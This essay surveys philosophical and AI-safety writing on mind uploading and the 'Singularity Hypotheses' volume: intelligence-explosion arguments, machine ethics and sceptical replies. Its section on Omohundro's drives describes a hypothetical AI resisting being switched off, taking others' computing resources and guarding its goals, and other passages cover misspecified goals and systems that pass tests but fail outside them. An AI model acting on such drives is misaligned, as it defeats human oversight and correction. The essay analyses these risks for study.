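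Bourget and Chalmers warned against directly comparing the main results of the 2009 survey and the later one, so the difference between them does not establish that philosophers had become more pessimistic about teletransportation. The later survey reached a much broader group, made it easier to choose several answers, and left out people who skipped a question or did not know the subject.

Comparing uploading with teletransportation within the 2020 survey is safer, although not exactly the same people answered both questions. Teletransportation produces a biological brain, so the greater pessimism about uploading may partly reflect doubts about whether a digital brain would be conscious. In the same survey, 39.2 percent accepted or leaned towards the view that some future AI systems will be conscious, and 26.8 percent rejected or leaned against it. The short description of uploading also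 did not specify whether the brain was replaced gradually or instantly, the distinction that mattered most to Chalmers.

### Surviving some forms of uploading but not others

In *The Fallacy of Favoring Gradual Replacement Mind Uploading Over Scan-and-Copy* (2015), Wiley and Koene argued that the distinction between gradual replacement and scan-and-copy does not deserve so much weight. If slow replacement preserves a person, they held, so does scanning the brain and building a copy elsewhere. Both men led or advised organisations that promote brain preservation or uploading, but their argument rests on the same point as the last step of Chalmers's optimistic argument, that it is hard to find a difference in principle between fast and slow uploading.

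Clas Weber, a philosopher at the University of Western Australia, answered them in *Selective Optimism about Mind-Uploading* (2025). He argued that it is rational to believe that people can survive gradual replacement but not scanning and copying. This is close to Dainton's position and to Chalmers's practical advice. It also fits the ordinary judgement about ships, in which the intermediate stages help keep the object the same. But anyone who holds this view has to explain why a sufficiently fast replacement kills. One explanation is that the old and new parts no longer work together long enough to support a single stream of experience, but such a limit would probably be vague.

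Bamford and Danaher (2017), in *Transfer of Personality to a Synthetic Human*, instead treated identity as something people partly construct together. Chalmers had predicted that once friends and relatives had uploaded gradually and behaved normally, most people would believe they had survived. On a social theory, this acceptance might help make the belief true, whereas on a further-fact theory everyone could be wrong. Chalmers's prediction therefore supports a conclusion about survival only if something like the social or deflationary view is correct.

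### Uploading without an intelligence explosion

None of these arguments about consciousness or identity requires superintelligence as a premise. Chalmers (2014) showed this when he republished the discussion as a separate chapter in *Mind Uploading*. He left out the argument for an intelligence explosion and changed "a post-singularity world" to "a future of artificial intelligence", but the thought experiments remained essentially the same. Accepting or rejecting the proportionality thesis gives no evidence about whether Dave survives.

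An intelligence explosion would make some kinds of uploading more feasible. Chalmers thought that people who died too early might have their brains preserved at low temperature until the technology arrived. According to Gizmodo's *This Survey Asked Neuroscientists If Memories Can Be Extracted From the Dead*, neuroscientists gave a median probability of about 40 percent that a whole brain could be emulated from preserved tissue, though their answers varied widely. This estimate does not cover whether the dead person would survive as an emulation.

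Reconstructive uploading depends far more on superintelligence. Chalmers imagined a machine rebuilding Einstein from his writings and other records, which would require it to infer how his brain was organised from very indirect evidence. Chalmers joked that he wrote about the singularity partly so that our successors might reconstruct him. Reconstruction also adds a problem about identity. If Einstein had had an identical twin, scans of the two might have been exactly alike, and it is hard to see how the choice of scan could determine which twin came back.

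Without superintelligent machines to keep up with, people would have one less reason to upload themselves. They might still do so to avoid death, a hope that the philosopher Diane Proudfoot criticised in the Springer volume.

To integrate with AI++ as an equal, even an accurately uploaded person would have to become superintelligent. Chalmers thought it reasonable to say that someone could survive this enhancement if it happened one component at a time, with enough psychological continuity at every stage. But a long series of small improvements could, in principle, also turn a mouse into a being like Einstein, and few people would say that the mouse had survived. If the mouse does not survive, a person enhanced in small steps might not either, so someone could survive uploading but not integration.

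## The Springer volume's case for superintelligence and its alternatives

Chalmers discussed enhanced and uploaded people mainly as a way for humans to keep up with superintelligent machines. In the Springer volume *Singularity Hypotheses*, Eden, Moor and colleagues (2013) treated such people as a possible singularity in their own right. The editors wanted contributors to restate the idea of a singularity as a "coherent and falsifiable conjecture" and then support or challenge it. The title is plural because they thought the word "singularity" covered more than one hypothesis.

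The overview chapter, by three of the editors and David Pearce, separates two scenarios. In the first, software-based minds improve themselves in runaway cycles, and each generation arrives sooner than the one before. The second comes from transhumanists, who favour using technology to overcome the limits of human biology. They expect enhancement to produce posthumans, who would be free of ageing and disease and far more intelligent than people today. This is a singularity in Chalmers's sense only if the enhanced minds create still more intelligent ones.

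Chalmers counted brain emulations as AI, along with sufficiently intelligent people with artificial parts in their brains, so his argument covers much of the editors' second scenario. Their first scenario is also narrower than his conclusion, because he expected the generations to come faster and faster, but his argument did not depend on this.

The book has 20 chapters. Four parts follow the overview, covering artificial superintelligence, its dangers, posthuman superintelligence, and scepticism. Steinhart's provisional contents list, *The Singularity Hypothesis*, pairs 17 of the chapters with 21 short comments, often by someone likely to disagree. Vinge and Kurzweil answered sceptics, for example, and the philosopher Jordi Vallverdú answered a chapter on machine ethics. The list includes no replies from the chapters' authors. In the symposium, by contrast, Chalmers answered everyone, so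 readers could see which objections he thought he could meet.

### Three claims by Muehlhauser and Salamon

Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon opened the case for artificial superintelligence. MIRI's *“Singularity Hypotheses” Published* (2013), an announcement from the institute where both had worked, gives their three claims:

1. There is a substantial chance that people will create human-level AI before 2100.
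2. If they do, there is a good chance that vastly superhuman AI will follow through an intelligence explosion.
3. An uncontrolled explosion could destroy everything people value, while a controlled one would benefit humanity enormously.

For the first claim, they weighed factors that could slow AI progress, such as the end of Moore's law or the collapse of society, against others that could speed it up, such as better algorithms, larger datasets and commercial incentives. For the second, they listed the advantages a machine would have over a brain. It could use more hardware than fits inside a skull, send signals much faster than neurons do, copy itself, and edit its own code. The third rests partly on the idea that almost any goal gives a machine a reason to gather resources, including those that people need to live.

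The first two claims follow the order of Chalmers's premises but replace his condition "absent defeaters" with probabilities, so the estimates already include the chance of a war or a ban on AI. This makes the claims more useful to someone deciding how much to worry, but also weaker. If "substantial" and "good" each meant 60 percent, the chance of both steps happening would be only 36 percent. Muehlhauser and Salamon did not need a higher figure, because the stakes in the third claim would make even a modest probability worth preparing for.

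However, a machine has the advantages of extra hardware and faster signals from the start. These are a stronger reason to predict that AI would soon surpass people than the proportionality thesis, which requires the gains to continue in later generations.

### Hanson on machines as descendants

Hanson's comment on the chapter, reprinted in full in *2012 Robin Hanson comment on “Intelligence Explosion: Evidence and Import”*, hardly addresses the first two claims. He thought the danger in the third had little to do with AI and, as in the symposium, treated it as a conflict between generations. He argued that values change faster when human power grows faster, so people now live alongside younger generations whose power and values differ more from their own. He rewrote Muehlhauser and Salamon's warning that machines might outdo us at everything and destroy us incidentally, replacing the machines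 with "descendants".

Hanson objected more strongly to Muehlhauser and Salamon's remedy. They wanted AI with "a transparent design with a clearly definable utility function", and they wanted the world to slow down until someone knew how to make that function stable and desirable. They distrusted brain emulations and the products of artificial evolution because these might have no clear place to specify goals. Hanson called this approach "value totalitarianism" and compared its supporters to rulers who give up economic growth to keep political control. He thought it could work only if transparent AI came early and was efficient, and either every team chose good values or the first successful team stopped all the others. He was wary of the concentration of power this would require, but allowed that the approach deserved consideration.

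The person who posted the comment replied that one could also call a nuclear weapon or a computer virus our descendant, but nobody would conclude that we should treat it like a child. A reader added that human generations have disagreed about gods and enemies but not about whether to turn the Earth and its inhabitants into computing material. In their chapter, Roman Yampolskiy and Joshua Fox made the related argument that human minds occupy a tiny part of the space of possible minds.

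These replies are fair. Hanson's comparison works only if the machines' values stay near the human range, the condition Chalmers attached to his proposal about law. Hanson's doubts about feasibility have held up better. The leading AI systems of 2026 are trained neural networks rather than transparent designs, and no team has stopped the others. But developers are therefore building the kind of system Muehlhauser and Salamon most distrusted.

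### Loosemore and Goertzel's search for a bottleneck

AI researchers Richard Loosemore and Ben Goertzel assumed that human-level AI would be built and asked what could then prevent an intelligence explosion. They published *Why an Intelligence Explosion is Probable* (2011) online before it became a chapter of the Springer volume. In their view, the explosion starts when a machine qualified to do AI research begins work at a laboratory. They argued that a machine that could only run a household would not be enough, because progress would still depend on how fast people think.

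They wrote H for human-level intelligence and counted a rise to between 100H and 1,000H as an explosion, even if it took a century. At 1,000H, they wrote, a scientist might go from school physics to the theory of relativity in a day. Einstein took about nine years, and a thousandth of that is a little over three days. They chose not to define intelligence precisely and relied on common sense. Without an exact measure or a tighter time limit, it is hard to say what observation would prove them wrong, so the chapter only partly meets the editors' demand for a falsifiable conjecture.

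They took their possible obstacles from a list that Anders Sandberg had posted to the Extropians' mailing list after a workshop, and added one about quantum computing.

| Possible bottleneck | Loosemore and Goertzel's answer |
|---|---|
| Economic growth and investment | Governments and companies would pour money into a working human-level AI, partly to beat their rivals. |
| Slow experiments | More intelligent researchers would find faster experiments. |
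| Complexity of software | The AI could leave its software alone and move to faster hardware. |
| Shortage of hardware | If the first AI needed a supercomputer, this would slow only the early stages. |
| Bandwidth | Separate machines could work on separate problems, and a single machine could run much faster before its internal connections limited it. |
| The speed of light | Signals in the brain are so slow that electronics could be 1,000 times faster before this mattered. |
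| Need for quantum computing | Nothing indicates that the brain depends on it, and engineers are already developing the hardware. |

Chalmers had discussed obstacles in general terms, and this list lets a critic point to a particular one. However, some of the answers depend on others. If software proves too complex, the machine is supposed to build faster hardware, but that takes laboratory work, which may be slow. If experiments cannot be sped up, the answer about software fails too.

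Loosemore and Goertzel therefore needed a good reply to the objection that the speed of experiments limits research. They observed that companies complain about the cost and scarcity of researchers, not about how long experiments take. They thought it would be too great a coincidence if research had reached two unrelated limits, one on researchers and one on the speed of experiments, at the same time. They concluded that the limit on experiments lies further ahead.

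But the coincidence isn't so strange, because a sensible laboratory divides its budget so that another dollar spent on staff does about as much good as another dollar spent on equipment. Both then limit its progress, and adding researchers helps but doesn't remove the equipment constraint. Additional intelligence would therefore probably speed up experiments somewhat, but the argument gives no reason to expect them to go a thousand times faster. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* reaches a more cautious conclusion about software. It accepts that experiments and training runs will slow progress, but notes that better algorithms have made both more efficient in the past and might continue to do so.

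Falling back on hardware creates another problem, because Loosemore and Goertzel counted faster thinking as greater intelligence and Chalmers did not. A human-level mind running 1,000 times as fast would meet their definition of an explosion without being AI+, let alone AI++. Their chapter therefore makes a stronger case for extremely fast change in the world than for the superintelligence in Chalmers's conclusion.

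### Bishop's alternative assumptions

In *Why an Intelligence Explosion is Probable*, Loosemore and Goertzel called it an absolute prerequisite that the AI understand its own design. Peter Bishop, a professional futurist, responded to the paper by looking for assumptions that could plausibly be false. He pointed out that people do not understand their own design, and that if the AI were a neural network, perhaps nobody, including the AI, would ever understand why it made the judgements it did. He also thought that machines would probably work in teams, as people do. He doubted the word "explosion" because we know of at most one case of an intelligent species creating another intelligence, and by his reckoning that took some 50,000 years.

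Bishop was right to expect networks that their makers cannot fully interpret. But such a machine might not need to understand itself to produce a better one, just as human developers can improve networks without fully understanding them. His objection therefore removes self-understanding as a prerequisite, which Loosemore and Goertzel should not have insisted on, and makes the explosion slightly more plausible.

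His historical point is weak evidence about speed. A species has to spend time inventing writing, mathematics and computers before it can create its first intelligent machine, and the machine would not have to repeat those inventions. Still, a single case cannot support a fast rate either. Bishop himself concluded that further development is probable and that nobody knows whether it would be explosive.

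### What a literal genie would do with a moral theory

The volume's second part concerns the goals a superintelligent machine would have. Chalmers had suggested some values to give it and noted how they might go wrong. Muehlhauser and Helm (2012) examined the options more systematically in *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics*, a version of their chapter "The Singularity and Machine Ethics".

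Muehlhauser and Louie Helm began by dropping the word "intelligence", because people associate it with honesty, modesty and other good qualities, and so expect an intelligent machine to have them too. They used the term "superoptimizer" instead, for a machine that is extremely good at achieving its goals in many environments, whatever the goals are.

Next they asked the reader to imagine an unstoppable genie and choose a moral theory for it. The genie will return in fifty years, demand a consistent set of moral principles, and enforce them throughout the universe forever. They called it a Golem Genie, after the creature of Jewish folklore that in some stories does exactly as it is told. It takes every instruction literally and can achieve its goals by methods nobody expected.

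- **Maximise pleasure.** The genie fills the universe with copies of the smallest possible mind, each repeating the most pleasurable experience possible. If the instruction covers only human pleasure, it might alter our brains so that we feel the greatest pleasure while lying motionless on the ground.
- **Minimise suffering.** It kills everyone painlessly, since nobody suffers if nobody exists.
- **Satisfy people's desires.** It changes the desires, as Chalmers had warned. One person's desires are often inconsistent, and different people's conflict, so it is easier to make everybody want to lie on the ground than to build a world that suits us as we are.
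- **Obey rules.** Rules conflict, and they leave cases out. A machine that must never harm a human has no permitted option when every choice, including doing nothing, harms someone.

Muehlhauser and Helm inferred that human values are complex and that nobody has yet written them down. They supported this with research on how the brain represents value, which suggests that people have a poor understanding of what they want. They recommended theories based on ideal preferences as a promising approach. These preferences are roughly what people would want if they knew more and reasoned better.

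Their point is only that most people would not want a universe full of tiny blissful minds and should therefore avoid asking for one by mistake. A committed utilitarian could object that our dislike of such a universe does not prove it would be bad, but the argument does not depend on that. It is less clear how far the argument applies to machines that people actually build. The genie is dangerous because it is enormously powerful and takes wishes literally, whereas a machine intelligent enough to reshape the world would presumably understand what its makers had meant. But it could understand their intention without caring about it, so this answer is reassuring only if training gives the machine the right motive.

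Muehlhauser and Helm also limited their claims to machines with an explicit utility function over states of the world. They set aside learning agents that only maximise reward, which they thought might never become superintelligent, and AI based on human minds. Developers have since made much of their progress with reinforcement learning. The chapter is therefore better as a warning about specifying goals than as a description of how the AI of 2026 might fail.

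### Omohundro's drives

The AI researcher Steve Omohundro argued that much more harmless goals could also lead to trouble. His chapter appeared as "Rational Artificial Intelligence for the Greater Good", although the provisional contents list calls it "Rationally-Shaped Artificial Intelligence". He imagined a robot whose only goal is to win at chess. It cannot win while it is switched off, so it has a reason to resist being switched off. More computing power would improve its play, so it has a reason to acquire more, perhaps from other people's machines. If someone changed its goal, it would win fewer games, so it has a reason to protect the goal.

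Omohundro called such tendencies drives. His list included self-protection, gaining resources, replication, preserving goals, efficiency and self-improvement. No one has to program them in, because they are useful for achieving nearly any goal. Bostrom's orthogonality thesis establishes at most that an intelligent machine could have a dangerous goal, whereas Omohundro gave a reason to expect dangerous behaviour even from machines with harmless ones. His argument also gives some support to Chalmers's chain of designers, since improving itself would help a machine achieve its goals. But the drive to preserve those goals might lead it to avoid creating a successor whose goals could differ.

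The drives belong in the first place to perfectly rational systems, which choose the action with the best expected result over their whole future. Omohundro knew that no real machine can do this. In *Autonomous Systems Will Be Approximately Rational* (2013), a post on his site Self-Aware Systems, he gave the cost of a straightforward calculation. If a system can observe *S* different states and take *A* different actions at each of *N* steps, the number of computing operations grows as

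*N* × *S*ᴺ × *A*ᴺ.

With ten states and ten actions, looking ten steps ahead takes about 10²¹ operations, or about 17 minutes on a computer that performs a billion billion operations a second. Looking twenty steps ahead would take about six million billion years. Omohundro therefore wrote about "rationally shaped" systems, which come as close to the rational choice as their computing power allows. He expected these systems to have the same drives.

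The strength of the drives would depend on how far ahead the system plans and how consistently it pursues one goal. A chess program that considers only moves on the board would not try to prevent being switched off, since it does not represent the off switch. The argument becomes more relevant as machines learn more about their own situation and take on longer tasks. Omohundro proposed building tightly restricted systems first and using them to help design less restricted ones safely, an approach similar to Chalmers's cautious intelligence explosion.

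### Yudkowsky's friendly AI and its critics

According to MIRI, Yudkowsky's chapter, "Friendly Artificial Intelligence", is a shortened version of a 2008 paper. In that paper he warned that the greatest danger of AI is that people conclude too early that they understand it. He argued that people imagine a machine's motives by asking what they would want in its place, although evolution, which produced human motives, will not produce a machine's. Designers therefore have to deliberately choose benign goals from an enormous range of possible ones.

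Yudkowsky distinguished two ways to fail. In a philosophical failure, designers build what they intended, but it turns out to be the wrong thing. They might believe that a certain political system would make everyone happy, give a machine the goal of establishing it, and succeed. In a technical failure, the machine does not do what its designers think it does. He illustrated this with a story, probably apocryphal, about an army that trained a neural network to recognise camouflaged tanks. The network seemed to work, but it had learned to recognise the weather, because all the photographs with tanks were taken on cloudy days and all the others on sunny ones.

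The moral theories Muehlhauser and Helm consider all fail for philosophical reasons, since the genie does exactly what each theory says. The tank story concerns a problem that would remain even if someone found the perfect theory, and it fits trained systems much better. A machine might behave well in every test because the tests share some irrelevant feature, and then behave differently outside them.

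The philosopher Colin Allen wrote the comment on Yudkowsky's chapter, and he and the ethicist Wendell Wallach wrote the one on Omohundro's. They approached the subject from machine ethics, a field concerned mostly with decisions that present or near-future machines must make. Critics had complained that their book *Moral Machines* (2009) gave friendly AI too little consideration. The LessWrong post *Allen Wallach on Friendly AI* records that they addressed this objection in a later chapter.

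Allen had set out some of his own doubts in *The Future of Moral Machines* (2011). He thought machines that could follow moral principles, let alone understand them, were still a remote prospect. He accused believers in the singularity of assuming that intelligence is fundamentally a computational process, and the optimists among them of assuming that the machines would be friendly.

The last charge does not apply to Yudkowsky, who wrote about friendly AI because he expected machines to be unfriendly unless someone made them friendly. Chalmers had avoided the assumption about computation by defining intelligence in terms of behaviour. As for the prospect Allen considered remote, language models can now apply written moral principles to new cases, though unreliably. Whether they understand the principles is still disputed, but the safety of a powerful machine depends more on what it does with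 them.

### Pearce's biological route

The third part of the volume covers the editors' other scenario. Pearce expected superintelligence to come from people who rewrite their own genes. His subtitle, quoted in the EA Forum's *Intelligence explosion*, refers to humans as "recursively self-improving organic robots". Enhanced people, with the help of specialised AI, would find further genetic improvements, and those would produce people better able to find the next ones. He called the result a biointelligence explosion and hoped it would end ageing and suffering.

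The loop has the same form as Good's and depends on its own version of the proportionality thesis. It also runs much more slowly if the changes have to be made in embryos. If each generation takes 25 years and brings a 10 percent gain, a hundredfold increase would take 49 generations, or 1,225 years. Editing the genes of living adults could shorten this, but many of the genes that affect intelligence act while the brain is developing.

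Pearce preferred the slow route because he wanted "full-spectrum" superintelligence, which includes a rich conscious life and an understanding of other beings' experiences, and he did not think that digital computers could be conscious subjects. If he is right, machines may never be superintelligent in the sense that matters most to him, but they could still be AI++ in Chalmers's sense and transform the world long before the 49th generation of enhanced humans is born.

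### Koene's balance of minds

Randal Koene, a neuroscientist, preferred to move human minds out of biology. He argued for "substrate-independent minds", which could run on different kinds of hardware, and thought brain emulation was the most practical way to make them. Chalmers had also wanted human-based AI to come first, chiefly because it would start with human values. Koene instead argued that selection operates everywhere, and that a species that cannot change its hardware will eventually lose in competition with one that can.

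He saw little hope in friendly AI because he thought the global cooperation it would require was unrealistic. He also thought it contradictory to want a machine that learns and adapts but has a goal that can never change. Humans already live in a rough balance with others of similar intelligence, none of whom can dominate everyone else. If people became emulations and improved together, they could preserve that balance at a higher level.

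The contradiction is not strict, because a machine could revise its beliefs and methods while its final goal stayed fixed. Koene's more practical worry, that nobody knows how to fix such a goal in a system that learns, is harder to answer. But his own proposal also depends on cooperation, because the first emulations could destroy the balance by making thousands of copies of themselves or running many times faster than their rivals. He thought the necessary projects could be complete within a few decades. Machine learning has advanced much faster than emulation since he wrote, so the competition he hoped to enter may be over before any human mind can take part.

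### Roden on what makes something posthuman

Pearce and Koene disagreed about the material a posthuman would be made of. The philosopher David Roden argued in "The Disconnection Thesis" that posthumans should be defined by their independence from a system he called the Wide Human, not by their material or level of intelligence. This system includes humans and their domestic animals, tools, cities and institutions. Its members need not be biologically human, but they have roles and purposes within it. On his definition, something is posthuman if technical change has made it independent of the system, or if it descends from something that became independent in this way.

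A superintelligent machine that works for a company and depends on people for its electricity, repairs and purpose would not be posthuman in Roden's sense. A colony of fairly simple machines could be, if it had left human society and now maintained itself and pursued its own ends. So could a group of enhanced people or emulations. Either of the editors' two scenarios, therefore, might or might not end in disconnection.

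It also lets Roden treat Vinge's "opaque wall" as a possibility without assuming that posthumans must be beyond human understanding. Some might be easy to understand and others might not, and we cannot tell in advance which kind will appear. Roden also thought we could not fully judge whether posthuman lives were good or bad until some existed, and by then we might be unable to undo what we had done.

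The definition is vague about how independent a machine must be, since almost nothing on Earth is wholly unaffected by human society. But it identifies a property distinct from intelligence. Most of the safeguards that Chalmers and Hanson discussed, from testing early systems to enforcing contracts, require machines to keep depending on people for something. A disconnected machine wouldn't depend on people, even if it were no more intelligent than its makers.

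## The Springer volume's sceptics

The editors of the Springer volume headed its last part "Skepticism". It has six chapters, according to Steinhart's contents list, *The Singularity Hypothesis*, and their authors deny different things. Theodore Modis, a physicist and forecaster, denied that the exponential trends behind many predictions would continue. Alessio Plebe and Pietro Perconti thought human-like AI possible but expected progress towards it to slow down. A panel of AI researchers doubted that an intelligence explosion would happen. The astrophysicist Eric Chaisson accepted that a technological singularity was coming but denied that it would be special. The other two chapters, one by Diane Proudfoot and one by Selmer Bringsjord, Alexander Bringsjord and Paul Bello, are mainly about whether believers have good reasons for their beliefs.

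### Curves that look exponential

Modis (2012), in *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen*, was arguing against Kurzweil, for whom the singularity is a time when people greatly enhance their minds by merging with their technology. Kurzweil's evidence was a large collection of exponential trends. Modis held that nothing in nature grows exponentially for long. Growth depends both on how much has already taken place and on how much room remains, so it is slow at the start, fastest in the middle and slow again near the end. The result is an S-shaped curve,

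*X*(*t*) = *M* / (1 + e^(−*a*(*t* − *t*₀))),

where *M* is the ceiling, *t*₀ the midpoint and *a* the steepness.

Early on, this curve is almost the same as an exponential one. Suppose a quantity starts at about 1 and doubles every year at first, but has a ceiling of 1,000.

| Year | Exponential | S-curve | Exponential is ahead by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1.0 | 0.1% |
| 3 | 8 | 7.9 | 0.8% |
| 5 | 32 | 31.0 | 3.2% |
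| 7 | 128 | 113.5 | 12.8% |
| 10 | 1,024 | 506 | 102% |
| 15 | 32,768 | 970 | 3,277% |

In year 5, an observer whose measurements were a few percent out could not tell which curve the quantity was on.

Modis thought an exponential and an S-curve were clearly different once the gap between them reached 15 percent, which happens when the S-curve is at 13 percent of its ceiling. To work out where on the curve we are now, he turned to Kurzweil's idea of a "knee" at which exponential growth suddenly becomes dramatic. Modis pointed out that an exponential curve has no knee, but he used the word for the time when growth begins to have a serious effect on society. From the histories of American oil, microchips and world population, he estimated that this happens at between 7 and 13 percent of the ceiling. If we are at the knee now, the trends can grow only by a further factor of 7 to 14, which he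 considered too little for a singularity.

The weak step is locating the ceiling, because the same early data are compatible with very different ceilings. If the ceiling in the example were a million, the value in year 5 would be 32.0 instead of 31.0. Modis's own work on population shows this problem. He got a ceiling below 10 billion people when he fitted an S-curve to the years from 1900 to 2009, but 1,750 billion, to be reached around 2700, when he used the years since the birth of Christ. He attached an uncertainty of up to 75 percent to the second figure, but the two differ by a factor of more than 170.

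The argument also has little force against Chalmers, because an S-curve with a high enough ceiling still passes the level of superintelligence.

### Kurzweil's and Vinge's replies

In a comment printed with the chapter, Kurzweil complained that Modis had taken the point about S-curves from Kurzweil's own book and used it against a position he did not hold. Kurzweil agreed that every technology levels off, but said that another then replaces it, as transistors replaced vacuum tubes and integrated circuits replaced separate transistors. He argued that the amount of computation a dollar buys keeps growing exponentially through these replacements. It had done so through five technologies, and he expected three-dimensional chips to be the sixth. He considered growth in GDP, car accidents and AIDS cases irrelevant because none of them is an information technology.

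Modis had partly anticipated this, arguing that a series of small S-curves itself forms a large S-curve, which levels off in turn. Kurzweil accepted that physics sets a final limit but calculated that computing could still improve by a factor of trillions before reaching it. Both therefore expected a limit, but their estimates of it differed by at least eleven orders of magnitude. Kurzweil based his estimate on the energy and matter that computing requires, while Modis relied on a rule of thumb about when people start to notice growth. But a physical limit shows only how far computing could improve, not whether a new technology will be ready each time an old one reaches its limit.

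Kurzweil also denied having equated intelligence with computing speed. He quoted a report to the US president about a planning problem that would have taken 82 years to solve in 1988 and took about a minute in 2003. Faster processors sped up the solution by a factor of about 1,000, and better algorithms by about 43,000. This was a favourable example, but it shows that a limit on hardware need not limit what computers can do.

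Vinge's reply was shorter and came closer to the main question, which he took to be what level of computing and software is needed for superhuman intelligence, and whether progress will reach that level.

### How Modis's forecasts turned out

Modis committed himself to dates and quantities, and most of his near-term forecasts have failed.

- **Microchips.** He expected the number of transistors on a processor to rise by a factor of less than eight before levelling off in the late 2020s. The Intel chip he cited for 2012 had about 3.1 billion, which would put the limit at about 25 billion. Thorstad's figure for the best circuits of 2022 is 114 billion.
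- **The internet.** He thought the rush to get online was over and that use outside America and Europe would level off at 33 percent within ten years. He expected a new wave only after a decade of slow growth. That slow decade never came, and roughly three-quarters of the world's people are now online.
- **The American economy.** He expected growth to slow progressively from 2013. It was faster in the ten years after 2013 than in the ten years before, though the earlier period included the financial crisis.
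- **Windows.** He took ever shorter gaps between versions as a sign that the technology was nearly exhausted. Windows 10 then went six years without a successor, longer than any version before it.

He was right that world population growth is slowing, but that trend was already well established.

His most ambitious forecast was of change in general. He collected lists of the most important events since the big bang and grouped the events into 28 milestones, ending with the internet and the sequencing of the human genome. He assumed that all 28 were equally important, and defined importance as the amount of change multiplied by the time until the next milestone, so a milestone followed by another 45 years later brings 1/45 of a unit of change a year. Kurzweil had used these data as evidence of acceleration. Modis fitted both kinds of curve to the data and got very different forecasts.

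| Next milestones | Exponential | S-curve |
|---|---|---|
| First | 2009 | 2033 |
| Second | 2015 | 2078 |
| Third | 2018 | 2146 |
| Fourth | 2020 | 2270 |

The exponential curve implied that a new milestone would arrive every six days by 2022 and that change would become infinite within a year. Nothing like this happened, so Modis was right to reject that extrapolation. The S-curve has not clearly done better. If the AI systems of the 2020s count as a milestone comparable to the internet, the first milestone it predicted came about a decade early. But there is no agreed test of what counts as a milestone, and Modis wondered whether milestones seem to crowd together only because people remember recent events best. He also admitted that one of his lists consisted of his own guesses.

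His remaining argument was that society restrains runaway trends without anyone planning it. From the mid-1920s, for example, American road deaths stayed near 24 per 100,000 people for about sixty years, even though the number of cars rose greatly. He believed that campaigners such as Ralph Nader, who demanded safer cars in the 1960s, were responding to a temporary peak, and that others would have done the same without them. Chalmers would call this a motivational defeater, so it is compatible with his conclusion. It is also not very reassuring, because the public had decades to react to visible deaths, and an intelligence explosion might allow much less time.

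### Plebe and Perconti's slowdown

Plebe and Perconti found none of the philosophical objections to human-like AI compelling. They doubted a singularity because they thought the recent history of AI and neuroscience pointed in the opposite direction. They proposed that further effort would bring ever smaller gains in intelligence.

Yudkowsky replied that diminishing returns are easy to postulate but much harder to fit to the past. If returns had diminished during evolution, the step from *Australopithecus*, an early relative of humans, to modern people should have taken far longer than the step from the first brains to *Australopithecus*, but it took far less time. Brains grew about fourfold in that later step, and Yudkowsky thought it odd to call what followed a poor return on that increase.

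Yudkowsky added that past progress came from a roughly constant outside pressure, either natural selection or human engineers, but that once AI systems design AI systems, their output becomes their input. He compared this to a nuclear reactor in which each neutron releases 1.0006 new ones on average, so the number of neutrons doubles every 1,156 generations unless something absorbs them. If the average is below 1, the reaction dies out. He argued that returns would have to fall off sharply just above the human level to prevent an explosion, and that nothing in the record suggests they do.

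The evolutionary half of this reply is a reasonable answer to anyone who thinks returns had been falling all along. The technological half is weaker, because the input was not constant. Thorstad later collected evidence that industries increased their research effort many times over to keep up the same pace. Returns could therefore have been diminishing for a long time while growing effort offset the decline, so they did not need to turn down suddenly at the human level. Yudkowsky was right in 2012 that sceptics had seldom modelled the feedback from AI systems designing AI systems, though economists have since done so.

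The slowdown hypothesis was badly timed as a prediction about AI's progress. Neural networks made a breakthrough in image recognition the year the chapter appeared, and progress has been rapid since. Plebe and Perconti later returned to the subject in light of deep learning and suggested a "pluralistic" singularity, in which intelligence consists of many separate abilities and spreads through society. No one yet knows whether returns diminish far above the human level.

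### What the AI researchers' panel concluded

In 2008 Eric Horvitz of Microsoft, then president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), convened a panel on the long-term effects of AI, which he chaired with Bart Selman of Cornell. AAAI's *Asilomar Meeting on Long-Term AI Futures* lists 25 participants, among them Andrew Ng, Tom Mitchell and Margaret Boden. They met in February 2009 at Asilomar in California, where molecular biologists had agreed on safeguards for genetic engineering in 1975.

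The Springer volume reprinted *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures*, an interim report by Horvitz and Selman (2009). It described "overall skepticism" about an intelligence explosion, a coming singularity and any large-scale loss of control over intelligent systems. One group of panellists suggested telling people outside the field that such outcomes were unlikely and directing attention to more immediate problems. But the panel also wanted more research on understanding and verifying the behaviour of complex systems. Some members wanted a better definition of "intelligence explosion" and a classification of the forms it might take, so that researchers could do technical work to estimate how likely each was. Chalmers published his definitions the following year.

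The panel's shorter-term recommendations covered privacy, cooperation between people and machines, and systems that can explain their reasoning. Members also discussed who would be liable when an autonomous system caused harm and how people would respond to machines that seemed to have feelings.

The report's only evidence against an intelligence explosion is expert opinion. Horvitz and Selman mentioned the researchers' reasons for being comfortable but did not explain them. The closest they came was remarking that AI scientists themselves found the pace of progress somewhat disappointing. The AI researcher Itamar Arel, commenting on the reprinted version (Horvitz and Selman 2012), read the report as a product of that disappointment. He thought a conceptual breakthrough might come soon, mentioned deep learning as a promising area, and warned that dismissing human-level AI could prove a historic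 mistake. Vinge's comment was friendlier. He agreed with the panel that better collaboration between people and machines was valuable, and considered it the most important way to get a good outcome.

Arel was right about deep learning, and nobody would now call progress in AI disappointingly slow. No intelligence explosion has occurred, so the panel's caution about one has not been refuted. Its advice on nearer problems has held up well. In 2009 Horvitz and Selman knew of no one using AI for sophisticated malicious software, but they urged researchers to prepare for it, and attackers now use AI routinely. The association's priorities have also changed. AIhub's *AAAI 2025 presidential panel on the future of AI research* (2025) reports that a new AAAI study covered 17 topics, and that Horvitz took part in the first of a series of discussions about it, which was on artificial general intelligence.

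### Chaisson's many singularities

In *A Singular Universe of Many Singularities*, Chaisson (2012) used "singularity" for any major evolutionary milestone, such as the first stars, the origin of life or the beginning of language. He thought a technological singularity was near but saw no evidence that it would matter more than the others.

He tried to put all these milestones on one scale by measuring what he called energy rate density, the energy flowing through each gram of a system every second. The Sun gives off 4 × 10³³ ergs a second and has a mass of 2 × 10³³ grams, so it scores 2. Living things and their machines score far higher.

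| System | Ergs per second per gram |
|---|---|
| Sun | 2 |
| Human body | 20,000 |
| Human brain | 150,000 |
| Laptop computer | 280,000 |
| Human society | 500,000 |
| Boeing 747 | 27,000,000 |

Chaisson used the measure as a guide to complexity and found that it had risen faster and faster over 14 billion years. He warned that it does not measure intelligence and that his data could not show whether machines would dominate people. He favoured coexistence, which he said had followed earlier transitions.

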